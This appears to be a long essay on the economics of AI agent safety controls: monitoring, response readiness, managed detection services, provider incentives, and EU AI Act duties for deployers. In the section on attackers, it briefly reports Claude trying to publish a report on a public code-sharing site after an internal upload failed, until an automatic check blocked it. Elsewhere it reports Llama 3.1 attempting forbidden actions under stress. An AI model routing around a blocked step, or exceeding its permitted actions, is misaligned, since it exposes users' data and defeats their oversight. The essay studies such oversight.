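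Unlike coding agents, these models predict and don't act, but testing them is still a form of monitoring. It helps only if someone then corrects a biased model, stops using it, or tells doctors to discount it. The published figures cover how many hospitals ran tests, but not what they did with the results. By contrast, Neely reports that in EY's September survey, 92% of organisations that put AI deployments through formal reviews found problems, and that the reviews changed decisions about deployment.

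Nong and colleagues also found that hospitals were more likely to test their models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or developed their own models. A hospital that can build a model has staff who can test one, so testing and expertise tend to occur together. We would expect this if testing and expertise were complements, but it could also happen because richer hospitals can afford more of both.

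Suppose half of all organisations are rich and half are poor. Each rich one has an 80% chance of buying monitoring and, independently, an 80% chance of hiring a response team. For each poor one, both chances are 20%. Overall, half of organisations have monitoring and half have a team. If having one were unrelated to having the other across the whole population, 25% would have both. Instead, 64% of the rich and 4% of the poor have both, or 34% overall. A researcher who ignored wealth would find that organisations with monitoring are more likely to have a response team, even though neither makes an organisation more likely to get the other.

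Comparing organisations of similar wealth would remove this pattern, but not one caused by cautious managers. A change in price would be a better test. If a provider started including monitoring for free and its customers then hired more people to respond to alerts, wealth alone would be a poor explanation, because a free product makes a firm only slightly richer. The theory of complements predicts this extra hiring.

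None of these studies, including the EY, IBM and hospital ones, makes such a comparison or estimates whether a safety measure prevents more loss in a readier organisation. EY and Oxford Economics could take a first step by using the answers they already have to report separately how organisations with only monitoring, only recovery, both or neither fared when an agent did something wrong.

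## Where the comparison with production fails

The view that controls need a mature organisation still relies heavily on studies of factory and office output. Preventing harm differs from producing output in several ways, some of which make readiness matter more than those studies suggest, and some less.

### Attackers go for the weakest point

A firm that protects its data may face people who look for whatever it has protected least, whereas nobody is trying to make a factory's slowest machine fail. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses city walls to illustrate three cases that the economist Jack Hirshleifer had analysed. In the total effort case, safety depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when builders all add to one wall. In the weakest link case, it depends on the wall's lowest point. In the best shot case, the city has several walls and its safety depends only on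 the highest.

Suppose a serious incident would cost a firm 100, and its agent can reach customer records by three routes. An attempt succeeds 60% of the time on an unprotected route and 15% of the time on a protected one. Each control protects a different route, except in the best-shot column, where all the controls guard the same route and only the best one counts. The table gives the expected loss from one attempt.

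| Controls in place | Weakest link: an attacker picks the easiest route | Total effort: mistakes fall evenly on the routes | Best shot: only the best control counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Against an attacker who knows which route is easiest, a firm gains nothing from its first control and 45 from its third. This strengthens the case that controls pay off mainly in ready organisations, because a control is worth most to a firm that has already covered the other routes. If only the strongest control matters (best shot), the order reverses and the firm with nothing in place gains most. If the attacker can't tell which route is easiest and picks one at random, the gains are those in the middle column, so the weakest-link result also depends on how much attackers know.

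An agent's mistakes usually resemble the middle column too, since the agent isn't searching for a gap. But an agent that looks for another way when something stops it can behave more like an attacker. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automatic check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked the attempt. At a firm whose only control was a limit on the internal drive, that limit could have made the outcome worse.

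People also adapt to controls over time. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a paper on AI in scholarly publishing, warns that detection can encourage evasion, and that sophisticated users may adapt to a control while ordinary users are still harmed by its false alarms. A firm that measures a control's benefit in the first month may therefore overestimate its later benefit.

Varian also models several people who each choose how much effort to make, and we can apply this to the departments of one firm. Under total effort, the department with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. Under weakest link, no department gains from being more careful than the least careful one, so the firm's safety depends on the department with the lowest ratio. If costs vary, adding departments then makes the firm less reliable, because a larger group is more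 likely to include one with a very high cost of effort. The average readiness of a large firm is then a poor guide to how well it can resist an attacker.

The departments could also all do nothing, since none gains by securing its own route while the other routes stay open. Varian thinks they would more likely settle on the best outcome that the least motivated department will accept. A central office with the authority to set one standard could do better, which may partly explain why universities that made IT decisions centrally had fewer breaches.

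### Harm to people outside the firm

A firm gets paid for most of what it produces, but it doesn't bear all the harm its agents cause. When an agent leaks customer records, the customers are harmed too. Choi sets the total damage from a breach at $1 + e$ times the firm's own damage. If society could choose both deployment and defence, it would solve the same problem as the firm, with $(1+e)\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$.

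Society therefore gains from defence whenever $(1+e)\lambda\theta$ is more than 1, even if $\lambda\theta$ is too low for the firm to spend anything. The best-contained firm in the earlier example ($\lambda = 0.25$, $\theta = 4$) spent nothing on defence. If outsiders lose as much as the firm does, then $e = 1$ and the best level of defence for society is $\sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 0.41, for each unit of AI deployed. Deployment should also fall from 5 to about 4.2. Skipping a control may therefore be best for a well-prepared firm but leave its customers with too much risk.

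In Choi's illustration for financial services, where $\theta = 2$ and $e = 1$, the firm prefers a deployment level of 1.84. The formula for joint control of deployment and defence gives about 0.53. If a regulator can limit deployment but can't make the firm spend more on defence, the best level is 0.26. For health care, with $e = 1.5$, the level falls from 1 to zero. The values of $e$ are illustrative, so the direction of these changes matters more than their size.

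Harm to outsiders can also change which of two organisations should get a control first. The example below uses invented savings, with Choi's values of $e$ for retail (0.3) and health care (1.5).

| | Ready retailer | Unready clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation's own loss prevented | 40 | 24 |
| Outsiders' loss prevented | 12 | 36 |
| Cost of the control | 30 | 30 |
| Return to the organisation | 10 | −6 |
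| Return to society | 22 | 30 |

The retailer would buy the control and the clinic wouldn't, although society would gain more from the clinic having it. Anyone who studied only the organisations' own losses would conclude that the control pays only at the retailer, which is the ready one. With other numbers, the same method could understate the advantage of being ready, since a well-run bank may hold records on millions of people and have the most outsiders to protect.

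Private returns can also be too high. If an attacker gives up on one firm and robs its neighbour, the first firm counts the whole loss as prevented, but society has gained little. So we need to know who bears the harm and where attackers go next before we can say that a control that pays a ready firm also pays everybody else. (The same gap between private and social loss can lead AI providers to spend too little on safety.)

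### Accidents that didn't happen

A firm that starts monitoring its AI agents has no count of the accidents it avoided, so it can't judge the benefit the way a shop can judge daily deliveries, by comparing this month's sales with last month's.

Research on car safety has this problem even though police have recorded crashes for decades. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that police reports cover only drivers who crashed. To measure the effect of seat belts, researchers would also need data on belted drivers who didn't crash. They conclude that research based on such reports can't identify the causes of accidents. IBM's studies have a similar gap because they cover only organisations that were breached.

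A single firm learns even more slowly. If a measure halves the yearly chance of a serious accident from 10% to 5%, the firm has a 60% chance of going ten years without one if it uses the measure and a 35% chance if it doesn't. Ten years without an accident is therefore only weak evidence that the measure works. The firm would need about 43 years without an accident before its record was ten times as likely with the measure as without it. Finding out whether the measure works better alongside a response team would take even longer.

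Managers can learn from their sales and costs which practices suit their computers, but they get very little feedback about safety. This weakens some of the evidence for complements more than the claim itself, because the joint adoption test works only if managers choose combinations of practices better than chance. If firms tend to buy alerts and response teams together, they may simply be following the same insurer's checklist.

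Blocks are an exception because they can record what they refused. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that under one kind of stress, Meta's Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden actions at a rate of 82% but completed them at a rate of 41%, because barriers outside the model stopped the rest. Anyone who counted only completed violations would have missed half of the attempts and been unprepared if a barrier failed.

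Firms can collect similar figures from their own agents. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included an action that the check refused, according to Anthropic. Some of those actions may have been harmless, so we can't count each refusal as a prevented loss. But a firm could ask an engineer to judge a sample of them and, within weeks, have a rough estimate of the harm prevented. An organisation with nobody to do this would still get the protection but would learn little about its value.

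### Rare and irreversible harm

Two measures can have the same average return but differ in value to a firm's owners. Suppose one prevents ten small accidents a year, each costing 1, and the other removes a yearly chance of 1 in 200 of losing 2,000. Both save 10 a year on average. But if the firm is worth only 1,000, the large accident would bankrupt it, and its owners couldn't lose more than 1,000. They would count the second measure as saving them 5 a year, and the other 5 would go to creditors and customers.

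The owners may also dislike the risk of ruin more than its average cost implies, which would make them value the second measure more. Choi assumes that firms care only about expected losses, but notes that a risk-averse firm would see a higher security cost. These two effects work in opposite directions, so we can't tell from the average loss alone whether a firm will spend too much or too little on preventing a disaster.

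Averages from studies can also leave out rare catastrophes. If one firm in a thousand has a catastrophic accident each year, a one-year study of 600 firms has a 55% chance of including none. Its estimate of how much controls save would then cover only smaller accidents. A control that looked wasteful in such a study could still be worth buying to guard against catastrophic ones.

When harm is irreversible, a firm's readiness to recover also no longer reduces the value of a control. The write block in the opening example saved 50 in a firm without tested backups and 20 in a firm with them. Suppose instead that the danger is an agent emailing customer records to a stranger. Backups can't get the records back, so both firms face a loss of 100. A block on outgoing data that halves this loss saves each firm 50. The block and backups are no longer substitutes, so having backups is no longer a reason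 to skip the block.

A response team can't get the records back either, though it may prevent a repeat. For this kind of harm, the valuable part of readiness is what a firm knows before anything goes wrong, such as which agents can reach customer data and which need to send email.

### Controls that build readiness

A firm can learn from logs which systems its agents use and which permissions they never need. Monitoring can help create readiness, as it did at the State Department, so a control with a poor return this year may raise the return on controls next year.

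In an invented two-year example, monitoring costs 10 a year and prevents losses of 5 in an unready firm and 40 in a ready one. An unready firm is already using agents and spends the first year training staff and assigning owners. Its chance of being ready by the second year is 70% if it also monitors its agents during the first, but 30% if it doesn't, because its staff are then preparing for problems they haven't seen.

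| | Start monitoring now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Return in year one | −5 | 0 |
| Chance of being ready in year two | 70% | 30% |
| Expected return in year two | 19.5 | 5.5 |
| Total | 14.5 | 5.5 |

Monitoring loses the firm 5 in the first year but raises its chance of gaining an extra 35 in the second by 40 percentage points. The firm therefore does better over two years by starting at once, although a manager who judged monitoring by its first year would cancel it. Starting at once is better whenever monitoring raises the chance of readiness by more than about 14 percentage points.

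The extra 35 is the difference between what monitoring prevents in a ready firm and in an unready one. Stronger complementarity between monitoring and readiness therefore makes early monitoring more attractive, provided that it helps create readiness. So part of the argument that monitoring pays off mainly in mature organisations is also a reason not to wait. But if nobody reads the logs, the chance of readiness stays at 30% and starting now just costs the firm an extra 5.

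Waiting to deploy agents differs from waiting to monitor agents that are already running. Zeng and colleagues' advice to firms in unready fields was about AI itself. A firm that postpones both gives up some output but takes on no risk from agents, while one that postpones only monitoring keeps the risk and loses a year of learning. A small trial with narrow permissions might provide much of the same knowledge, because staff can study an agent's mistakes before they do much damage.

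Factories also learn by using new machines, but information is the main product of monitoring. A firm that buys a machine and learns nothing still gets the machine's output.

### How people respond to protection

In 1975 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safer cars by driving less carefully. A seat belt makes a crash less harmful, so a driver in a hurry has less reason to slow down. In Chicago Booth Review (2016), he recalled finding that the first US car safety rules, from 1966, led to more accidents but less harmful ones, so the number of driver deaths did not change. He called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it to redo it. He still defends the theory and says the open question is the size of the effect.

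The size of the response matters because only a large increase in use can cancel the benefit of an effective control. If a control cuts the harm per use by a share $s$, total harm falls as long as use grows by a factor of less than $1/(1-s)$. Use would have to double to offset a control that halves the harm per use, and rise tenfold to offset one that cuts it by 90%.

Later studies of cars mostly found a smaller response than Peltzman did. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behaviour, but the direct effect of the safety devices appeared to be much larger. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that seat belt use reduced deaths, with no significant evidence that drivers compensate. But the reduction was considerably smaller than the US road safety agency had estimated,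 so drivers may have compensated in ways the study couldn't detect.

Evidence from other kinds of protection is mixed. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, fitted an eye tracker to either a helmet or a baseball cap and gave the wearers laboratory tests. Those in helmets took more risks, although a helmet couldn't protect them from anything in the tests. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found the effect its title describes but concluded that compensation is "at best partial". The literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites studies on both sides for bicycle helmets and car safety systems.

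Work alongside machines is a closer parallel to AI. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others checked boards that a robot had apparently inspected first. The robot marked 91 of 96 defects correctly. Of the five it missed, the students checking after it found 3.3 on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. The students checking after the robot still searched almost the whole of each board, so they seem to have paid less attention in a way that a supervisor watching them would probably not have noticed.

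The robot still helped overall. A student and the robot together missed about two of the 96 defects. Students working alone would have missed about 15 if their miss rate on those five defects had held for all 96. But people may slacken more as their partner improves. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy*, earlier experiments found no slacking when the partner was moderately reliable, and a poor partner could make people try harder.

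Users of coding agents also appear to check less when checking becomes routine. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, although they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

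Auto mode let through 116 dangerous commands and the testers let through 910. On those figures, users would have to expose themselves to nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to cancel the benefit of switching to auto mode. Anthropic found that business customers using auto mode produced only about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). This comparison has weaknesses, since teams that adopt auto mode may already be more productive, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure how much authority the agents had. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. Maheshri and Winston make the same criticism of driving simulators, because people who face no real danger don't weigh risks as they would on the road.

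The margin appears smaller in Anthropic's data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. If auto mode led to more than 2.6 times as many flagged sessions, the total harm would be higher. Anthropic doesn't give the totals, so we can't tell whether extra use cancelled any of the gain.

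Some wider use is clearly happening. *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually leaves three or four sessions running at once and looks in when needed. According to Anthropic, he returns to manual review for work that affects other teams, so he takes more risk with his own work than with theirs. Experience has a similar effect even without a new control. The Decoder reports that users with about 750 sessions let Claude Code run without approvals more than 40% of the time, twice the rate for new users, but interrupt it in about 9% of its steps, compared with 5% for new users.

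An inconvenient control can also do harm by leading people to avoid it. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and Gusto adopted auto mode partly because tired engineers were moving towards doing the same. For those engineers, an automatic check that interrupts them less may increase protection, even if it also encourages longer unattended runs.

Readiness matters here because someone has to notice how use is changing. Suppose two firms each lose 100 a year to agent accidents and install a control that halves the harm per task. One keeps its agents' workload the same and saves 50. The other triples the workload, and its losses rise to 150. It may still be better off from the extra output, but customers whose data the agents handle bear part of the extra loss. A firm that tracks what its agents do can anticipate this and limit the expansion,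 though ready firms also have the most reason to expand.

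## Whether readiness can be bought or required

A firm with nobody to answer alerts can hire a contractor, rely on the company that supplies its AI, or have another AI system read the alerts, instead of building its own response team. A government can also require deployers to be ready. If any of these works, an unready firm could buy alerts together with the means to respond to them, instead of going without both.

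### Hiring someone to answer the alerts

In managed detection and response (MDR), an outside company watches a client's systems day and night and acts on signs of an attack. The company usually relies on endpoint detection software installed on the client's machines. A client that buys only the software has to respond to the alerts itself.

Managed detection and response (MDR) costs far less than an in-house security team. Sophos, which sells MDR, describes a client in North Carolina that pays $8,467 a year. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) puts the full cost of a junior security analyst in the US at about $59 an hour, so keeping one on duty around the clock would cost more than $500,000 a year.

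Most of the evidence that MDR works comes from insurers and sellers. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) analyses the company's own insurance claims. A group called Akira was involved in more than 40% of the ransomware claims in 2025. Two thirds of Akira's attacks came at night or on weekends, and many took only minutes or hours from entry to encryption. About 60% of the victims had leading endpoint detection software. All the victims that escaped full encryption also had MDR.

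This fits the view that alerts need someone to answer them, but it has the same gap as IBM's 97%. At-Bay doesn't say how many firms escaped, or how many had MDR and still lost their files. It adds that none of its own MDR customers made an Akira claim in 2025, but doesn't say how many it had. With 100 customers and a 1% yearly chance of a claim, even a useless service would have a 37% chance of a year without one. At-Bay sells MDR as well as insurance. In Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*, its security chief for customers said that nothing comes close to MDR, but also that firms not ready for it can get "almost the same level of protection" from effective endpoint detection. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the 60%.

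Sophos' *Optimize Your Cyber Insurance Position* reports a larger benefit, with an average insurance claim of $75,000 for MDR users and $3 million for firms with only basic endpoint protection. The figures come from a survey of 232 organisations about 282 claims, according to Sophos' *Quantifying ROI*. Every organisation surveyed had made a claim, so the survey can't show whether MDR prevents incidents. The $3 million also looks high compared with At-Bay's average claim of $221,000.

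Insurers' prices suggest a smaller effect. Cowbell, an insurance provider, gives a 12% discount to British customers of Sophos' MDR service and 8% to those who use a Sophos detection tool without the service. If insurers believed MDR cut expected claims by anything like 97.5%, competition should push the discount well above 12%, even allowing for their other costs.

In the survey, claims were most predictable among MDR users and least predictable among firms that ran detection tools themselves, according to Al Bawaba. We would expect this if a tool's value depends on who responds to its alerts, because in-house staff vary more than contractors do.

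### What the client still has to do

Suppose incidents would cost a firm $H$ a year. The detection software covers a share $c$ of this harm and flags a share $d$ of what it covers. The contractor may act without asking on a share $a$ of the flags, and always succeeds. The firm's own staff act in time on a share $r$ of the rest. The saving is

$$S = H\,c\,d\,[a + (1-a)\,r].$$

The table uses invented values, with $H = 100$, $d = 0.8$ and, once the firm hires a contractor, $a = 0.8$.

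| | Unready firm | Ready firm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm covered ($c$) | 50% | 90% |
| Flags its own staff act on ($r$) | 5% | 75% |
| Saving with its own staff only | 2 | 54 |
| Saving with the contractor | 32.4 | 68.4 |
| Gain from hiring the contractor | 30.4 | 14.4 |

The unready firm gains twice as much because the contractor substitutes for staff it doesn't have. But the contractor helps more when the firm's inventory of its systems is more complete. Raising the unready firm's coverage from 50% to 90% would save only 1.6 without the contractor and about 26 with it. MDR therefore makes firms depend much less on in-house response but more on knowing their own systems. Marsh McLennan similarly stresses that firms have to use their security tools comprehensively.

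The client also has to authorise the contractor to act. If $a$ is zero, the contractor can only pass on the warning, and the saving still depends on the client's staff. The HSE's security supplier emailed it about unhandled threats the day before the encryption, and the HSE didn't respond well enough to stop the attack. In a case At-Bay describes, attackers with a stolen login began probing a client's network at 2:10 a.m. At-Bay's team spotted them within 10 minutes and disabled the login within 15. A contractor can act that fast only if the client has authorised it beforehand.

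Restoring systems also mostly stays with the client. SC Media describes MDR teams as taking "the first steps" of a response. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Cowbell's average ransom payment fell by about 44% between 2022 and 2025, and that its director of claims partly credited clients' response plans and backups.

None of these figures concerns AI agents, and the service may not work as well for them. A contractor can respond to a stolen login in much the same way at every client. But when an agent deletes a table, the contractor sees a valid login giving a valid command, and has to know whether somebody asked for the deletion.

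### What the AI provider can supply

An agent's provider can start the agent with narrow permissions, store its logs, and watch for trouble across all customers. Narrow default permissions make protection depend less on the customer's readiness, as Microsoft's security defaults seem to have done for logins. When the provider stores the logs, the customer needs someone who can interpret them only after something has gone wrong. Monitoring across customers can reveal a pattern that no single customer would notice, but if the provider can only notify the customer, the customer still has to respond. A provider that has the power to pause the agent has to know what the pause would interrupt.

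Providers may also lack the incentive to do enough. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that serves several competing firms. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training. The firms then negotiate their fees, add safety training of their own, and compete for customers. A firm's effective safety effort is

$$k + n^{\rho},$$

where $k$ is its own effort, $n$ is the provider's, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general training carries over to the firm's task. The two efforts add up, so they are substitutes by assumption. Each firm has a target $K$ and supplies whatever the provider hasn't, so $k = \max(0, K - n^\rho)$.

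The firms bear the losses from accidents, and the provider benefits from a safer model only through the fees it can charge. Suppose there are ten firms, each unit of effort costs 1, $\rho$ is 0.5 and $K$ is 8. If the firms pay by subscription and the provider has enough bargaining power to get half of the gains, it chooses $n = 6.25$. This counts as 2.5 units for each firm, and each firm adds 5.5. Given how the firms respond, the industry's total profit would be highest at $n = 25$, which would count as 5 units for each firm, and each would add only 3.

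Effective safety is 8 in both cases, but the provider's underinvestment makes safety more expensive because ten firms each pay for work the provider could have done once.

This holds only if every firm can make up the shortfall, and Tsoy assumes that the firms are identical. Suppose we add an unready firm for which safety effort costs 16 times as much. If accident costs are inversely proportional to effective effort, its target is only 2. The provider already supplies 2.5, so the firm adds nothing. If the provider had supplied 5, the unready firm's accident costs would be half as high, and the other ten firms' would be the same. The provider's underinvestment therefore does the most harm to the firm that can't make up for it.

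The result might reverse if the efforts formed a chain, as when a provider sends an alert and the customer has to respond. Tsoy's "safety effort" means extra training data, not monitoring or permissions. The model covers frequent and fairly minor errors, such as toxic replies or a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice. It leaves out catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare doesn't count the harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy did not have in mind errors like an agent destroying a company's only copy of its records.

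### AI that reads the alerts

If attention is the scarce resource, a language model that reads alerts could make it cheap. Casoria and colleagues model this for a security operations centre, the team that investigates a large organisation's alerts. The model answers correctly with probability $E$. A correct answer leaves the analyst with a fraction $\eta$ of the original work, mostly writing prompts and checking. After a wrong answer, the analyst redoes the whole task and also loses a fraction $\beta$ of the original time. The remaining work, as a share of what it was, is

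$$E\eta + (1 - E)(1 + \beta).$$

Casoria and colleagues set $\eta$ at 0.75, based on trials and field data. The table compares two of their accuracy levels.

| | 92% accurate | 58% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst finds errors late ($\beta = 0.75$) | 83% | 117% |
| Analyst spots errors at once ($\beta = 0$) | 77% | 86% |
| Correct answers need no human time ($\eta = 0$, $\beta = 0$) | 8% | 42% |

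With late discovery, the model has to be right at least 75% of the time to save any work. Casoria and colleagues conclude that most of the set-ups they simulated would lose money, and that the main way to make one profitable is to let an accurate model work without human review.

The accuracy figures come largely from multiple-choice tests of obsolete models, so current models should do better. But if people still spend the usual time checking the output, even a perfect model would save only 25% of the work.

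This matters most to an unready firm. On Casoria and colleagues' assumptions, 1,000 alerts a day take about 69 hours of analysts' time, so the 100 a day they describe as typical for an organisation would take nearly seven. The 92% accurate model would reduce this to a little under six hours, which doesn't help a firm without an analyst. If nobody had to review the model's correct answers, the work would take about half an hour.

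The field evidence mostly concerns organisations that already have analysts. Casoria and colleagues cite work by Ronal Singh and co-authors, who followed 45 analysts for ten months and found that they used language models to make sense of alerts and had a lighter workload. James Bono, Justin Grana and Alec Xu linked AI assistance to a roughly 30% reduction in the average time to resolve an incident. In 2025 Diana Kramer and co-authors found that people writing incident summaries considered it harder to fix an inaccurate draft than to start from a blank page. These results concern speed and effort, and don't show how much loss the AI prevented.

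When AI makes it easy to read every alert, the authority to act on them does seem to become the scarce resource. Suppose the unready firm in the MDR example uses AI to read every alert but doesn't let it act on any. If its staff then act on 20% of flags instead of 5%, its saving rises from 2 to 8. If the AI may also act alone on 80% of flags, and does so as reliably as the contractor, the saving is about 34.

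Whether to grant that authority depends on what a mistaken action would cost. Suppose stopping a real incident saves $50,000. If pausing a coding agent for an hour costs $500, the AI should pause it whenever the chance of a real incident is above about 1%. If the agent handles a hospital's admissions and a pause costs $25,000, the AI should pause it only when the chance is above one in three. An AI reviewer or a contractor can estimate the chance, but somebody at the organisation has to know what the pause would cost. The firm still needs to be ready, but more of that readiness consists of decisions it can make in advance, during office hours.

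Letting AI act alone also creates a new risk that its mistakes will cause breaches. Casoria and colleagues calculate that full autonomy pays off at their large centre only if such mistakes cause fewer than about one breach every seven years, given an average US breach cost of $10.22 million. They leave out critical alerts and the work of containment and recovery, where authority matters most.

### What European law asks of deployers

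Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, directly requires some readiness from organisations that use high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, education or credit decisions. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. Most coding agents would fall outside these rules, even if they could damage a database.

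Deployers don't have to comply yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July and postponed it. According to the law firm Steptoe, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 26. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

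The delay came partly because European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for companies that provide AI. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only add time. That time could still help deployers that aren't ready, but mainly if they start keeping logs and training people before the deadline.

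Combining duties, as Article 26 does, makes economic sense where monitoring and response are complements. In the opening example, a rule requiring only alerts would cost the firm 15, while a rule requiring both alerts and a response team would leave it 10 better off.

### One minimum or graded duties

The best argument for a uniform minimum is that people harmed by an AI system need protection however small the organisation that uses it. A patient's records are as private at a village clinic as at a large hospital. Small organisations also can't count on attackers ignoring them. At-Bay found that the ransomware group Akira chose targets by the network equipment they used, and that the average ransomware claim from firms with under $25 million in revenue rose 40% in 2025, to $422,000. Lighter duties for smaller firms might make them easier targets. A single standard is also simpler to inspect,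 and it gives suppliers a reason to build one affordable product that meets it.

The case for grading is that much of the cost of readiness is fixed. Alerts and a team cost the firm in the opening example 50 and save it 60. A firm with a fifth as much at stake would pay the same 50 but save only 12. Even if the programme also saved outsiders 12, the total saving of 24 would be less than half the cost. If the small firm's AI provider supplied a block on writing to live data for 3, the firm would save 10 and outsiders another 10. That is a total saving of 20 for 3, compared with 24 for 50 under the full programme.

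Lawmakers often base duties on an organisation's size because it is easy to measure. The 2026 amendments simplify documentation for small and medium-sized firms and for somewhat larger ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But size is a poor guide to capacity. A software company with 20 staff may be able to stop an agent within a minute even if a council with 2,000 staff can't.

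It would be better to grade requirements by how much authority the agent has. Every deployer would have to keep expected harm below the same level, but could choose how. A deployer with nobody on duty at night could hire a contractor or stop its agent from writing to live data until morning, while one with a practised team could let the agent keep working. This answers much of the argument for uniformity, although a regulator would need some way to compare how much a write block and a response team each reduce expected harm.

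A regulator could also set a minimum effort for the provider. In the example based on Tsoy's model, raising the provider's effort from 6.25 to 25 would cost it 18.75, save the ten ordinary firms a total of 25, and make the unready firm safer. Tsoy warns that too strict a minimum could drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, but enforcement is the weakest point of requirements for readiness. A deployer can name an overseer, send that person on a course and file the certificate without giving them the time or authority to stop anything. This would be the symbolic adoption that Angst and colleagues described in hospitals.

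The temptation to fake compliance is greatest for the firms that most need to change. The large firm above gains 10 from real compliance, so it has little reason to pretend. The small firm loses 38, so if false paperwork costs it 2, it will fake compliance unless the expected fine is more than 36. Graded duties reduce this temptation by lowering the cost of real compliance, but they also give firms a reason to understate how powerful their agents are.

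Checking documents would catch few of these cases. An inspector could instead set off a harmless alert on a Saturday night and time how long the deployer takes to pause the agent. This test would work equally well for an in-house team, a contractor or an automatic shutdown.
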